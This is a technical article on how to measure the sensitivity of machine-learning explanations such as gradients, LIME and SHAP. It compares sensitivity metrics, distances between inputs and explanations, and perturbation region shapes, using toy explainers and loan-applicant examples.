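# Choosing Distance Metrics and Perturbation Shapes for Testing Explanation Sensitivity

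## What an explanation-sensitivity test measures

In an explanation-sensitivity test, the tester slightly changes an input that a machine-learning model has already scored, recomputes the explanation for the model's prediction and measures how much the explanation has changed. The result matters whenever someone acts on an explanation. For example, a loan applicant who learns that her debts counted most against her will assume that they would still count most if she earned a few euros more, and she may plan accordingly.

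Between 2018 and 2020, researchers proposed the measures now in common use. All of them depend on which input changes the tester allows, and published tests differ on this more than their shared vocabulary suggests.

### Models, explainers and attributions

A model $f$ takes an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, a list of $d$ attributes such as age, income and debt, and returns a prediction $f(x)$, which may be a class or a score. An explainer $E$ takes the model and the input and returns an explanation $E(f, x)$. An explanation can be a small stand-in model or a set of similar cases, but most sensitivity tests deal with attributions, which are lists of $d$ numbers that measure each attribute's part in the prediction.

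The simplest explainer is the gradient. Its attribution for attribute $i$ is the rate at which the model's output changes as that attribute changes:

$$E_i(f, x) = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

The function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ has gradient $(5, 2)$ at the input $(2, 5)$. Raising the second attribute to 5.1 changes the gradient to $(5.1, 2)$, so a change in one attribute changes the attribution of the other. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Sarpong and Commey place gradient methods among the explainers that need the least computation, since they take only one or two backward passes through the network. They also report that raw gradients do not vary smoothly with the input in practice.

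Many tests also use two other explainers, LIME and SHAP. LIME fits a simple, usually linear, model to the predictions on perturbed copies of the input. SHAP divides the prediction among the attributes using the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) ran both on 32 datasets in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, and sensitivity was one of their measures.

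### Why similar inputs should get similar explanations

*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a review of the formulas researchers use to describe explanations, points out that users apply an explanation to other inputs they perceive as similar, and make bad decisions if it does not hold for those inputs. An unstable explainer also lets an adversary change the explanation to whatever they prefer by altering the input imperceptibly.

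Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, offer two more arguments. An explanation meant to be valid around a point should stay roughly constant near it. And an explanation used as a simplified model in place of the real one has to hold over at least a small neighbourhood. In their experiments, explanations often failed to do this. In one experiment, they searched for a small change to a photograph of a bull mastiff. The classifier predicted the same breed with almost the same probability (0.7308 before, 0.7307 after), but the gradient-based explanations of the two images looked remarkably different.

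However, this expectation has limits. *ExSum* (2022) gives the example of a decision tree that splits on the second attribute at the root, with the values 2.99 and 3.01 on opposite sides of the split. The tree sends these two nearly identical inputs down different branches, where it probably consults different attributes, so a correct explainer should give them different explanations.

Model sensitivity, which is how much the prediction $f(x)$ changes when the input changes, is different from explanation sensitivity, which is how much the explanation $E(f, x)$ changes. Subhash and colleagues stress that either can exceed the other, and two models with one input attribute show this when the gradient is the explanation. The output of $f(x) = 0.01\sin(100x)$ stays between −0.01 and 0.01. From $x = 0$ to $x = \pi/100$, a distance of about 0.03, the output returns to its starting value while the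 gradient goes from 1 to −1. For $f(x) = 1000x$, the same step changes the output by more than 30 but leaves the gradient unchanged.

Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, derived theoretical results implying that locally smooth models lend themselves to stable explanations. A poor score may therefore be due to the model rather than the explainer. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, object to standard tests for this reason. When they added uniform noise of up to 0.05 to an image, their classifier got about half of the noisy copies wrong, and at 0.06 it got 85% wrong. Comparing explanations across those copies mostly measures the classifier. They propose counting two inputs as similar only if the model's outputs are also close. This isolates the explainer better, but it also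 excludes inputs near a decision boundary, where a rejected applicant has most reason to want an explanation.

LIME and SHAP explanations can also change when the input does not, because both methods usually rely on random sampling. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ran each of their explainers 50 times per input and found that SHAP's ranking of the attributes was generally more reproducible than LIME's. A tester who doesn't run the explainer repeatedly on the same input can mistake this random variation for sensitivity.

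### Three measures

The perturbation region $R(x)$ is the set of changed inputs $x'$ that the test allows. $D$ is a distance between explanations, and $\rho$ is a distance between inputs.

Max-sensitivity is the largest change in the explanation anywhere in the region:

$$S_{\max}(x) = \max_{x' \in R(x)} D\big(E(f, x'), E(f, x)\big).$$

It comes from *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019), which defines the region as all inputs within a fixed radius $r$ of the original input.

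Average-sensitivity is the expected change when $x'$ comes from a stated distribution $P$ over changed inputs:

$$S_{\text{avg}}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim P}\Big[D\big(E(f, x'), E(f, x)\big)\Big].$$

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, defined it alongside a version of max-sensitivity.

The local stability ratio, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola introduced, divides each change in the explanation by the change in the input that produced it and takes the largest result:

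$$L(x) = \max_{x' \in R(x),\; x' \neq x} \frac{D\big(E(f, x'), E(f, x)\big)}{\rho(x', x)}.$$

For example, suppose $f(x) = 2x^2$, whose gradient is $4x$, and the input $x = 1$ can change by up to 0.1 in either direction. The gradient is 4 at the input and 3.6 or 4.4 at the ends of the range, so max-sensitivity is 0.4. If every change in the range is equally likely, average-sensitivity is 0.2. The ratio of the change in gradient to the change in input is 4. Halving the range halves max-sensitivity to 0.2 and average-sensitivity to 0.1 but leaves the ratio at 4, so a max-sensitivity figure means little unless its radius is also reported.

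Max-sensitivity and average-sensitivity can differ greatly for the same explainer. If an explanation moves by 1 in one hundredth of the region and not at all elsewhere, max-sensitivity is 1 and average-sensitivity is 0.01. Pereira and colleagues report both, arguing that an acceptable average can hide a single large deviation. Subhash and colleagues raise the opposite worry, that a few isolated points can determine the maximum and misrepresent an otherwise smooth explainer. Which measure is more relevant depends largely on how the input is changed. An adversary will look for the hundredth where the explanation moves, whereas ordinary measurement error will mostly miss it.

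The ratio behaves differently from both when the explanation jumps. For example, $f(x) = \max(0, x - 3)$ is a shifted copy of the ReLU, the kinked function inside many neural networks. Its gradient is 0 below 3 and 1 above. At the input 2.99 with a radius of 0.1, the largest change in the gradient explanation is 1, so max-sensitivity is 1. But inputs just above 3 are barely more than 0.01 away, so the ratio can get arbitrarily close to 1/0.01, or 100, without reaching it. As the input moves closer to 3, max-sensitivity stays at 1, while the ratio's limit rises to 1,000 at 2.999 and 10,000 at 2.9999. If the input is exactly 3 and the gradient there is set to 0, max-sensitivity is still 1, but the ratio has no upper bound.

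Yeh and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer max-sensitivity for gradient explanations of ReLU networks: it stays finite as long as the attributions are bounded. In a region of radius $r$, with the same distances in both measures, the two satisfy

$$S_{\max}(x) \le r \cdot L(x),$$

so a finite ratio puts a ceiling on max-sensitivity, though a finite max-sensitivity puts none on the ratio. The ceiling can also be loose. At 2.99 it is $0.1 \times 100 = 10$, ten times the true value. None of this makes the ratio a bad measure. It detects abruptness, which max-sensitivity does not. But it has no natural passing mark, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used it only to compare explainers with one another.

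A metric's name does not reliably identify its formula. *FRInGe* (2026) rescales every attribution vector to length 1, then reports a "Max Sensitivity" score that divides by the size of the input change, which makes it a local stability ratio. That score is not comparable with max-sensitivity computed from the original formula.

### The constant explanation

An explainer that returns $(0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25)$ for every applicant and every model scores zero on all three measures, in any region and under any distance. Yeh and colleagues acknowledged this when they proposed max-sensitivity. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) repeats the warning and reports a rather high sensitivity for its own explainer, Greedy-AS. It suggests this is because Greedy-AS follows the model's decision boundary closely and so picks up the model's own sensitivity. That is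 plausible, but a ranking that rewards low sensitivity would still penalize Greedy-AS.

Low sensitivity is therefore useful only alongside evidence that the explanation reflects the model. Yeh and colleagues pair it with infidelity, the mean squared difference between the change in output that the attributions imply and the change that actually occurs. When they averaged the gradient over noisy copies of each image in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, max-sensitivity fell from 0.86 to 0.23 and infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84, so the explanations became both more stable and more faithful. But ranking explainers by sensitivity alone can still favour a less faithful one. In the same experiments, a smoothed version of another explainer, integrated gradients, had a max-sensitivity of 0.22 and an infidelity of 1.52, while an explainer built to minimise infidelity scored 0.35 and 0.51.

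How much sensitivity to tolerate depends on what the explanation is for. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola imagine an image classifier that relies partly on background noise. Someone debugging the classifier needs the explanation to include the noisy pixels, even though they are unstable. But a user who wants to understand the pictured object needs an explanation that includes only the stable parts, and may reasonably require it to be more stable than the model.

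### What the tester has to choose

Every sensitivity test settles the following, whether or not the tester writes it down:

- the distance between inputs, which fixes how a year of age trades against a thousand euros of income;
- the shape of the perturbation region;
- the size of the region;
- the search method, meaning how the tester finds or samples changed inputs within it;
- the filter, which discards some changed inputs, such as those that alter the prediction or could not occur in reality;
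- the distance between explanations.

Bhatt and colleagues define max-sensitivity using one distance for inputs, another for explanations, and a neighbourhood with a set radius around the original input. The neighbourhood contains only points from a dataset for which the model makes the same prediction as it does for the original.

The usual input distance is a $p$-norm of the change. For a change $\delta = x' - x$ and a number $p \ge 1$,

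$$\|\delta\|_p = \big(|\delta_1|^p + \dots + |\delta_d|^p\big)^{1/p}.$$

The $p$-norm is the sum of the absolute changes when $p = 1$ and the straight-line distance when $p = 2$. As $p \to \infty$, it approaches the largest single change, $\max_i |\delta_i|$, called the max-norm or $\infty$-norm. The change $(0.3, 0.4)$ has length 0.7 under the 1-norm, 0.5 under the 2-norm and 0.4 under the max-norm, so a radius of 0.45 includes it only under the max-norm.

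Some papers specify the distance metric and perturbation shape more clearly than others. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) uses 50 random directions on a 2-norm sphere of radius 0.1, after rescaling the attributes to a common spread. *DocXEval* (2026) gives a formula that bounds an unspecified norm by $r$, but samples by adding uniform noise between $-r$ and $r$ to each entry. This sampling fits the formula if the norm is the max-norm, but not if it is the 2-norm, because the noise can move an input with four attributes as far as $2r$.

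The classification of regions by shape comes from Subhash and colleagues. They describe spheres around the input as a common choice, observe that the sphere turns into a cylinder when the distance counts a single attribute, and use a hyperbox for changes to one attribute or a group of them. For the hyperbox they draw on Dandl, Casalicchio and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Regional Descriptors*, who built such boxes for another purpose: there the box is itself the explanation, showing how far a customer's details could change without altering the prediction. The review does not say which shape is right. It leaves that to the application. The four shapes are these:

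- A ball contains every input within a fixed distance, the radius, of the original under a stated norm.
- A segment contains the inputs that differ from the original in one attribute, within limits, and match it in all others.
- A cylinder contains the inputs in which one attribute, or a few, stay close to the original while all others are free.
- A hyperbox contains the inputs whose numeric attributes each lie in a given interval and whose categorical attributes each take a value from a given set.

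On a plot with income on the horizontal axis and age on the vertical axis, an applicant is a dot. The 2-norm ball is a disc around the dot, the 1-norm ball is a diamond, and the max-norm ball is a square. A hyperbox is a rectangle, which may be wide in income and narrow in age, and the dot need not be at its centre. The income segment is a short horizontal line through the dot, so age stays fixed. The income cylinder is a vertical band of the same width that runs the full height of the plot, so age can take any value. The segment and the cylinder are easy to confuse in prose because both single out income.

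### Two toy explainers

Two artificial explainers make the effect of these choices easy to calculate. Both explain the same model, which has four numeric attributes on a common scale. Explainer A gives the first attribute the attribution $3x_1$, and Explainer B gives it $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4$. All their other attributions are constant. Explainer A could be the gradient of a model that contains the term $1.5x_1^2$, but Explainer B could not be the gradient of any smooth model, because its first attribution depends on $x_2$ while its second is constant. Explainers need not be gradients, however.

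Since only one attribution ever changes, every $p$-norm gives the same distance between two explanations from the same explainer. For a change $\delta$, this distance is $|3\delta_1|$ for A and $|\delta_1 + \delta_2 + \delta_3 + \delta_4|$ for B.

| Change to the input | A's explanation moves by | B's explanation moves by |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ rises by 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| all four attributes rise by 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
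| $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ rise by 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| $x_1$ rises by 0.1 and $x_2$ falls by 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |

If a tester changes only the first attribute, explainer A will appear three times as sensitive as B, but A's explanation will not change if only the other three attributes do. Even when all four can change, which explainer gets the higher score depends on the norm that defines the ball.

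## Choosing distances between inputs and between explanations

The toy model had four attributes on a common scale, which real data rarely has. A loan applicant's age comes in years and her income in euros. Under the straight-line distance, one year then counts as much as one euro. A ball of radius 500 lets her income change by up to 500 euros and her age by up to 500 years. Shrinking the radius to 2 gives a sensible range for age but limits the change in income to 2 euros. If the bank switches to recording income in thousands of euros, the same radius allows income to change by up to 2,000 euros, and the test result can change even though the applicant and the model's behaviour have not.

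A tester may use one distance to define the ball and another as the divisor in the local stability ratio, as in some published metrics.

### Dividing by the spread of each attribute

The usual remedy is to divide each change by a number $s_i$ that reflects how widely attribute $i$ varies in the training data:

$$d_s(x, x') = \sqrt{\sum_i \left(\frac{x'_i - x_i}{s_i}\right)^2}.$$

$s_i$ is most often the standard deviation. He, Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, use the 1-norm version, which adds up $|x'_i - x_i| / s_i$. They wanted to measure whether a person would notice tampering in a record, and they argue that a given change is more noticeable in an attribute with a narrow spread. Confusingly, they call this measure "sensitivity", although it concerns only the input.

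A few extreme values can greatly increase the standard deviation. If five applicants earn 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40 thousand euros, the standard deviation of their incomes is about 7,100 euros. If the last applicant earns 400 thousand instead, it rises to about 149,000 euros. A radius of 0.1 standard deviations then allows each applicant's income to change by up to 14,900 euros instead of 710.

The median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the values from their own median, avoids this. Here it is 5,000 euros with or without the outlier. But it is zero for any attribute that has the same value for more than half of the applicants, and the tester cannot divide by zero. This happens with past defaults if more than half have never defaulted on a loan. For normally distributed data, the median absolute deviation is about 0.67 standard deviations, so the same radius describes a smaller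 ball than it would with the standard deviation.

Both scales describe how much applicants differ from one another, which may have little to do with how large the errors in one applicant's record could be. Ages in a loan portfolio may vary by ten years either way, but banks rarely get an age wrong. If the test is about measurement error, the typical error of each attribute is a better divisor than its spread.

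### Following correlations

Scaling treats attributes as unrelated. If older applicants tend to earn more, raising age and income together produces a more ordinary applicant than raising one and lowering the other. Mahalanobis distance takes account of this through the covariance matrix $V$ of the training data:

$$d_M(x, x') = \sqrt{(x' - x)^\top V^{-1} (x' - x)}.$$

The ball becomes an ellipsoid, tilted so that it reaches furthest in the directions in which the data varies most. For two attributes with correlation $c$, and changes of $a$ and $b$ standard deviations, the formula reduces to

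$$d_M = \sqrt{\frac{a^2 + b^2 - 2cab}{1 - c^2}}.$$

If two attributes have a correlation of 0.6, raising both by 0.3 standard deviations gives a Mahalanobis distance of 0.34, while raising one and lowering the other by the same amount gives 0.67. The scaled distance is 0.42 in both cases.

This can change which of two applicants is closer to a third. Suppose the original applicant is 40 and earns 30,000 euros, the standard deviations are 10 years for age and 10,000 euros for income, and the correlation between age and income is 0.6.

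| Distance from the original applicant | Aged 37, earning €33,000 | Aged 44, earning €32,000 | Closer applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw units | 3,000 | 2,000 | aged 44 |
| Divided by standard deviation | 0.42 | 0.45 | aged 37 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.67 | 0.40 | aged 44 |

The order matters most when the tester draws changed inputs from a dataset, as Bhatt and colleagues do. Suppose these two are the only other applicants nearby, and the toy model's first two attributes are age and income, measured in standard deviations. At a radius of 0.43, the scaled distance includes only the 37-year-old. Explainer A's explanation changes by 0.9, while Explainer B's does not change because the fall in age cancels the rise in income, so B looks perfectly stable. The Mahalanobis distance includes only the 44-year-old, for whom A's explanation changes by 1.2 and B's by 0.6, so B looks half as sensitive as A.

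He and colleagues use Mahalanobis distance to measure how far an altered record departs from the data. But their formula, as written, measures its distance from the original record, so an altered record can score well by staying close to an original that was already unusual.

The matrix $V$ also makes distances unreliable when attributes nearly duplicate each other. If two attributes have a correlation of 0.98, moving each 0.1 standard deviations in opposite directions gives a distance of 1.0. With a correlation of 0.99, the same move gives 1.41. Few datasets are large and clean enough for the tester to be sure which correlation is right. If one attribute is an exact sum of others, as total debt may be, $V$ has no inverse, and the tester has to drop an attribute before computing distances.

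### Percentage changes

Another way to remove units is to divide each change by the attribute's own value. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, do this to both parts of the local stability ratio. Their relative input stability is

$$\max_{x'} \frac{\left\| \dfrac{E(f,x) - E(f,x')}{E(f,x)} \right\|_p}{\max\left( \left\| \dfrac{x - x'}{x} \right\|_p,\; \varepsilon \right)},$$

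where the inner divisions are attribute by attribute, $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number, and higher scores mean less stability. They chose percentages because different explainers produce attributions of very different sizes, which makes the original ratio hard to compare across explainers.

Percentages suit attributes such as income, where a rounding error tends to grow with the amount. Near zero, they can exaggerate small changes. An extra 10 euros doubles a debt of 10 euros but increases a debt of 20,000 euros by only 0.05%. For an applicant with no debt, the percentage is undefined. The floor $\varepsilon$, which defaults to one millionth in Quantus, a software library for evaluating explanations, applies to the length of the whole vector of percentages. It therefore guards against a changed input that is almost identical to the original, but does not solve the problems with percentages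 near zero.

Percentages are especially unsuitable for standardised data. Standardising subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, so an applicant aged 41, in a population with mean 40 and standard deviation 10, has a standardised age of 0.1. Adding one year raises the standardised age to 0.2, an increase of 100%, but raises the age in years by only 2.4%.

*Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (Văduva, Oprea and Bâra, 2026) may have this problem. It adds random noise to each numeric attribute, with a standard deviation equal to 3% of the attribute's value, or 0.03 if the value is exactly zero. The algorithm scales the data before adding the noise. If that scaling centres each attribute on its mean, nearly average incomes get almost no noise. A standardised income of 0.001 gets noise with a standard deviation of 0.00003, while an income of exactly 0 gets a thousand times more.

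### Categories and mixed data

Employment types have no natural distance between them. Coding employees as 1, the self-employed as 2 and pensioners as 3 would place employees nearer to the self-employed than to pensioners only because of the numbering. The simplest alternative is to assign 0 if the categories agree and 1 if they differ. He et al. count mismatches this way across all attributes, a measure they call sparsity, because someone checking a short record is more likely to notice a change if several fields differ. The count does not depend on the size of the changes, so one extra euro of income counts as much as a new profession.

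Many models instead receive a separate 0-or-1 column for each category. A switch from employee to self-employed then changes two columns, which is a distance of 2 under the 1-norm, 1.41 under the 2-norm and 1 under the max-norm. Dividing these columns by their standard deviations puts rare categories farther away. If a category covers half the applicants, its column has a standard deviation of 0.5, so entering the category is a change of 2 standard deviations. If it covers 1% of applicants, the change is about 10 standard deviations.

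In 1971, the statistician John Gower proposed a distance for data with both numeric and categorical attributes, calculated as an average over the attributes. Each numeric attribute contributes its change divided by its range in the data, and each categorical attribute contributes 0 for a match or 1 for a mismatch. With three numeric attributes and one categorical attribute, a mismatch adds 0.25 to the distance, the same as moving income from the lowest value in the data to the highest. A ball of radius 0.1 therefore contains no category changes, and a ball large enough to contain one also contains unreasonably large changes in income. The tester can give mismatches a lower weight, but has to justify that weight. It is often clearer to leave categorical attributes out of the distance and list which ones may change.

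### Distances inside the model

All of these distances compare inputs as they appear in the data. Agarwal and colleagues argue that the comparison should also include how the model processes those inputs. In their toy example, a small neural network gave every changed copy of an input the same class, but its hidden-layer representations of some copies were more like those of inputs from the other class. They argue that explanations should differ when the model's behaviour differs, even if the class stays the same.

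Their relative representation stability therefore divides the percentage change in the explanation by the percentage change in the model's internal representation of the input. This requires access to the hidden layers, which an outside auditor may not have, and the tester has to choose a layer. ReLU units often output exactly zero, so calculating the percentage change can again mean dividing by zero. Their relative output stability, proposed for models whose hidden layers are inaccessible, divides instead by the absolute change in the logits, the raw scores from which the model derives its class. Multiplying every logit by 10 therefore reduces the score to a tenth, even though the predicted class and the percentage change in the logits' gradients stay the same.

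Agarwal and colleagues tested seven explainers, including a random control, on credit, bail and income data, with 100 inputs per dataset and 50 changed copies of each. The version of the score based on inputs always had a lower median than the other two. This difference means little because the three versions divide by different quantities, so it is more useful to compare explainers within one version. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, was the most stable explainer on the version based on representations, ahead of the others by 12.7% on average.

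Whether to use such a distance depends on who would be harmed by instability. It gives a fairer test of the explainer, because it does not penalise an explanation for changing when something inside the model has really changed. But an applicant who gets a different explanation after a trivial correction to her form cannot see the hidden layer, so the new explanation misleads her just as much even if the hidden layer did change.

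### Comparing the sizes of attributions

The distance between explanations raises the same problem of units. A gradient attribution for income has units of score per euro, and one for age has units of score per year. Suppose a model's score rises by 0.02 per year of age and 0.00002 per euro of income. If the standard deviations are 10 years and 10,000 euros, an increase of one standard deviation in either attribute raises the score by 0.2, so the two matter equally. Yet doubling the income attribution would move the raw gradient vector by only 0.00002. Income therefore has almost no effect on the raw distance between gradients, even though it dominates the raw distance between inputs. Multiplying each attribution by its attribute's standard deviation converts both to score per standard deviation, which makes them comparable.

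Even then, the Euclidean distance depends on the overall size of the attributions. An explainer that multiplies all its attributions by 10 becomes ten times as sensitive. Rescaling each explanation to length 1 before comparing solves this, as does using the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. As *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) notes, the cosine distance is half the squared Euclidean distance between the rescaled vectors. The squaring makes changes look smaller, so a cosine distance of 0.01 corresponds to a Euclidean distance of 0.14.

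Rescaling also hides real changes. If every attribution falls to a tenth of its former value, the cosine distance is 0. That is appropriate when only the balance between attributes matters, but not when a reader uses SHAP to see how many points each attribute took off her score, because SHAP attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline.

Agarwal and colleagues use percentage changes, which avoid this but can give the least important attributes the most influence. For example, an attribution that rises from 0.001 to 0.01 has changed by 900%, while one that falls from 0.6 to 0.3 has changed by 50%.

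### Comparing ranks and top attributes

Many readers of an explanation look mainly at which attributes come first. Rank correlations compare the order of all the attributes. Spearman's correlation for $n$ attributes without ties is

$$1 - \frac{6 \sum_i g_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)},$$

where $g_i$ is the number of places that attribute $i$ moves. Kendall's correlation is the share of attribute pairs that keep their order minus the share that reverse. Top-k overlap is the share of the $k$ highest-ranked attributes that the two explanations have in common.

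These measures can contradict the Euclidean distance. Suppose an explanation assigns the attributions $(0.32, 0.30, 0.28, 0.10)$ to debt, income, age and years in the job. One change to the input turns these into $(0.28, 0.30, 0.32, 0.10)$, so age replaces debt as the main reason. Another turns them into $(0.70, 0.20, 0.08, 0.02)$, so debt accounts for most of the prediction.

| Measure | Age replaces debt | Debt dominates |
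|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| Cosine distance | 0.006 | 0.21 |
| Spearman's correlation | 0.2 | 1 |
| Kendall's correlation | 0 | 1 |
| Top-2 overlap | 0.5 | 1 |
| Top-3 overlap | 1 | 1 |

The second change is much larger than the first when measured by Euclidean or cosine distance. Rank correlation and top-2 overlap show a serious difference for the first change and none for the second. Top-3 overlap does not detect either change.

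Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) found the same conflict in practice in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*. They reran SHAP on the same inputs with different samples of background data and counted how often two runs differed by more than a threshold taken from randomly generated explanations. On the credit dataset Give Me Some Credit, the share rounded to 0% when they used Euclidean distance, but was between 10% and 65% when they compared the top three attributes, depending on the model and the sampling method. Part of this gap may come from the thresholds, since they generated the random explanations differently for each kind of measure. The differences went beyond attributes swapping third and fourth place, since the top attribute differed in 42.9% of comparisons with one neural network and random sampling.

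When there are many attributes, rank correlations can also be affected more by changes in the order of unimportant attributes than by changes at the top. With 20 attributes, swapping the first and second leaves Spearman's correlation at 0.998. Reversing the order of the bottom ten, whose attributions may all be close to zero, lowers it to 0.75. *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (2026), which ranks training documents, rejects Spearman's correlation partly for this reason.

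Top-k measures focus on the attributes people read. *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (2025) uses three of them because researchers care most about the top attributes. One of them, average overlap, also accounts for order by averaging the overlap at every depth from 1 to $k$. When age replaces debt, the overlap is 0 at depth 1, 0.5 at depth 2, and 1 at depths 3 and 4, for an average of 0.63. Rank-biased overlap gives each further depth less weight, by a factor $p$ between 0 and 1. In the version Hwang and colleagues use, the same pair of explanations scores 0.38 with $p = 0.5$ and 0.86 with $p = 0.9$.

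The choice of similarity measure can decide a study's result. Burger, Walter and Le (2024), in *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates*, replaced words in short texts to change their LIME explanations, and counted an attack as successful if the similarity between the original and new explanations fell below a threshold. At a threshold of 50%, the success rate on a set of tweets was 7% under rank-biased overlap with $p = 0.9$, 88% under the Jaccard index (the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in the two lists combined) and 0% under a weighted version of that index. It was 100% under what they call Kendall's distance, a result they attribute mostly to LIME's own random variation. Their printed formula, however, counts the positions at which the two lists differ, so one new word at the top can push every other word down a place and make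 the lists look entirely different. Three similarity measures also give different results in FASS, a benchmark for the stability of attributions.

### Small shifts in heat maps

For images, the attributes are pixels, and people usually view the attributions as a heat map. Suppose the three most important pixels form a vertical line, and after a tiny change to the image the line moves one pixel to the right. A viewer would hardly notice the shift, but the top-3 overlap between the two heat maps is zero.

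Kamath, Mittal and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* (2023) that top-k overlap and rank correlation make explanations look more fragile than they are. Under these measures, random noise can appear as damaging as an attack designed to change the explanation. Kamath and colleagues propose counting a top pixel as matched if the other explanation has a top pixel within $w$ pixels of it horizontally and vertically. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, two sets of small images, allowing a shift of one pixel raised the top-k overlap after an attack from about 40% to over 90%.

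Their measure can also change which training method scores higher. They compared ordinary training with adversarial training, in which the model learns from images altered to mislead it. For integrated gradients on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, the top-k overlap after random noise was 0.26 with ordinary training and 0.19 with adversarial training. When they allowed shifts of three pixels, the overlap rose to 0.71 and 0.73, respectively.

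The point about small shifts is convincing, but higher scores are not evidence for the new measure, because Kamath and colleagues prove that widening the window can never lower the score. Allowing shifts of up to three pixels in any direction gives each pixel a window of 49 pixels. One of their ImageNet experiments uses the top 1,000 pixels. If these were well scattered, their windows could cover 49,000 of the 50,176 pixels in an image of the usual size, and almost any other map would match. In their survey, 70% of responses agreed with the tolerant measure, but they counted every response as agreement unless the participant preferred the original map to the altered one, so guessing could also have produced a majority.

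Structural similarity, which engineers developed to judge image quality, is another option. For each small window of the two heat maps $u$ and $v$, it compares the means $\mu$, the variances $\sigma^2$ and the covariance $\sigma_{uv}$:

$$\frac{(2\mu_u\mu_v + c_1)(2\sigma_{uv} + c_2)}{(\mu_u^2 + \mu_v^2 + c_1)(\sigma_u^2 + \sigma_v^2 + c_2)},$$

and then averages over the windows. The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero. They also give a window that is blank in both maps a perfect score of 1. If 90% of the windows are blank and the highlighted parts have nothing in common, so that the other windows score 0, the average is still 0.9.

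Neither measure applies directly to tables, where the order of the columns is arbitrary and so a column has no meaningful neighbours. The closest equivalent to a small shift is attribution moving between two strongly correlated columns, such as income and monthly salary. Adding the two columns' attributions together before comparing explanations prevents this movement from counting as instability.

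### Giving top attributes more weight

Văduva and colleagues propose a compromise between size and rank for business users, the Credibility Index via Explanation Stability (CIES). They rank the attributes by the absolute size of their original attributions and give the attribute with rank $r_j$ the weight

$$w_j = \frac{1/r_j}{\sum_i 1/r_i}.$$

With 20 attributes, the top five carry 63.5% of the weight instead of 25%. The index averages the weighted change over the noisy copies of the input and compares it with the weighted size of the original explanation:

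$$\text{CIES}(x) = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\text{average over } x' \text{ of } \sum_j w_j\,|E_j(f,x') - E_j(f,x)|}{\sum_j w_j\,|E_j(f,x)|}\right).$$

A score of 1 means that the explanation never moved.

They computed it for four kinds of tree-based model on data about customer churn, credit risk and staff turnover, with 100 test cases and 20 noisy copies of each. The weights sometimes changed which model looked more stable. On the churn data, LightGBM scored higher than XGBoost with the weights (0.879 and 0.848), but slightly lower when all attributes were weighted equally (0.804 and 0.811).

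Văduva and colleagues conclude that CIES discriminates better than equal weighting, because a statistical test found a significant difference between the two scores in all 24 comparisons. But the test shows only that the scores differ, and the model averages spread less under CIES (0.70 to 0.97) than under equal weights (0.59 to 0.96). To show that CIES is better, they would need a separate indication of which explanations deserve trust.

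CIES also fits its stated purpose less well than it seems to. The motivating example is an explanation whose most important attribute changes after a minor change to the input. In the four-attribute example above, the weights are 0.48, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.12. If every noisy copy produced the explanation in which age replaces debt, CIES would be 0.91, well above the paper's 0.8 threshold for high credibility. If every copy produced the one in which debt dominates, it would be 0.12. The ranks determine the weights, but the index applies those weights to changes in attribution size, so two attributes with similar attributions can swap places and barely lower the score.

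### Matching the measure to the reader

A suitable measure is one that registers a change when the reader would act differently because of it.

| What the reader uses | Measure that fits | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A short list of reasons in no particular order | Top-k overlap, with $k$ equal to the length of the list | Order and size |
| A list with the main reason first | Rank-biased overlap with a low $p$ | Size |
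| The number of points each attribute cost | Euclidean distance, in the units of the prediction | Swaps between nearly equal attributes |
| The balance between attributes | Cosine distance | Changes in overall size |
| A heat map, judged by eye | Overlap that tolerates small shifts | Shifts smaller than the window |

If a bank's rejection letter gives three reasons, then $k$ should be 3, whatever the software's default. The tester should also check that the third and fourth attributes are distinguishable. Conti and colleagues use their repeated runs to compare the distributions of the attributions and find the longest list of top attributes whose distributions are all clearly separate. If this list stops at two, part of any instability in the third reason is likely to be random variation in the explainer, and the bank might do better to give two reasons.

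Hwang and colleagues, like many others, rank attributions by absolute size, which ignores their signs. If income goes from counting 0.3 in an applicant's favour to counting 0.3 against her, its rank and the top-k overlap stay the same, even though she would take the opposite advice from the explanation. For a letter that lists reasons for rejection, the tester should rank only the attributes that counted against the applicant.

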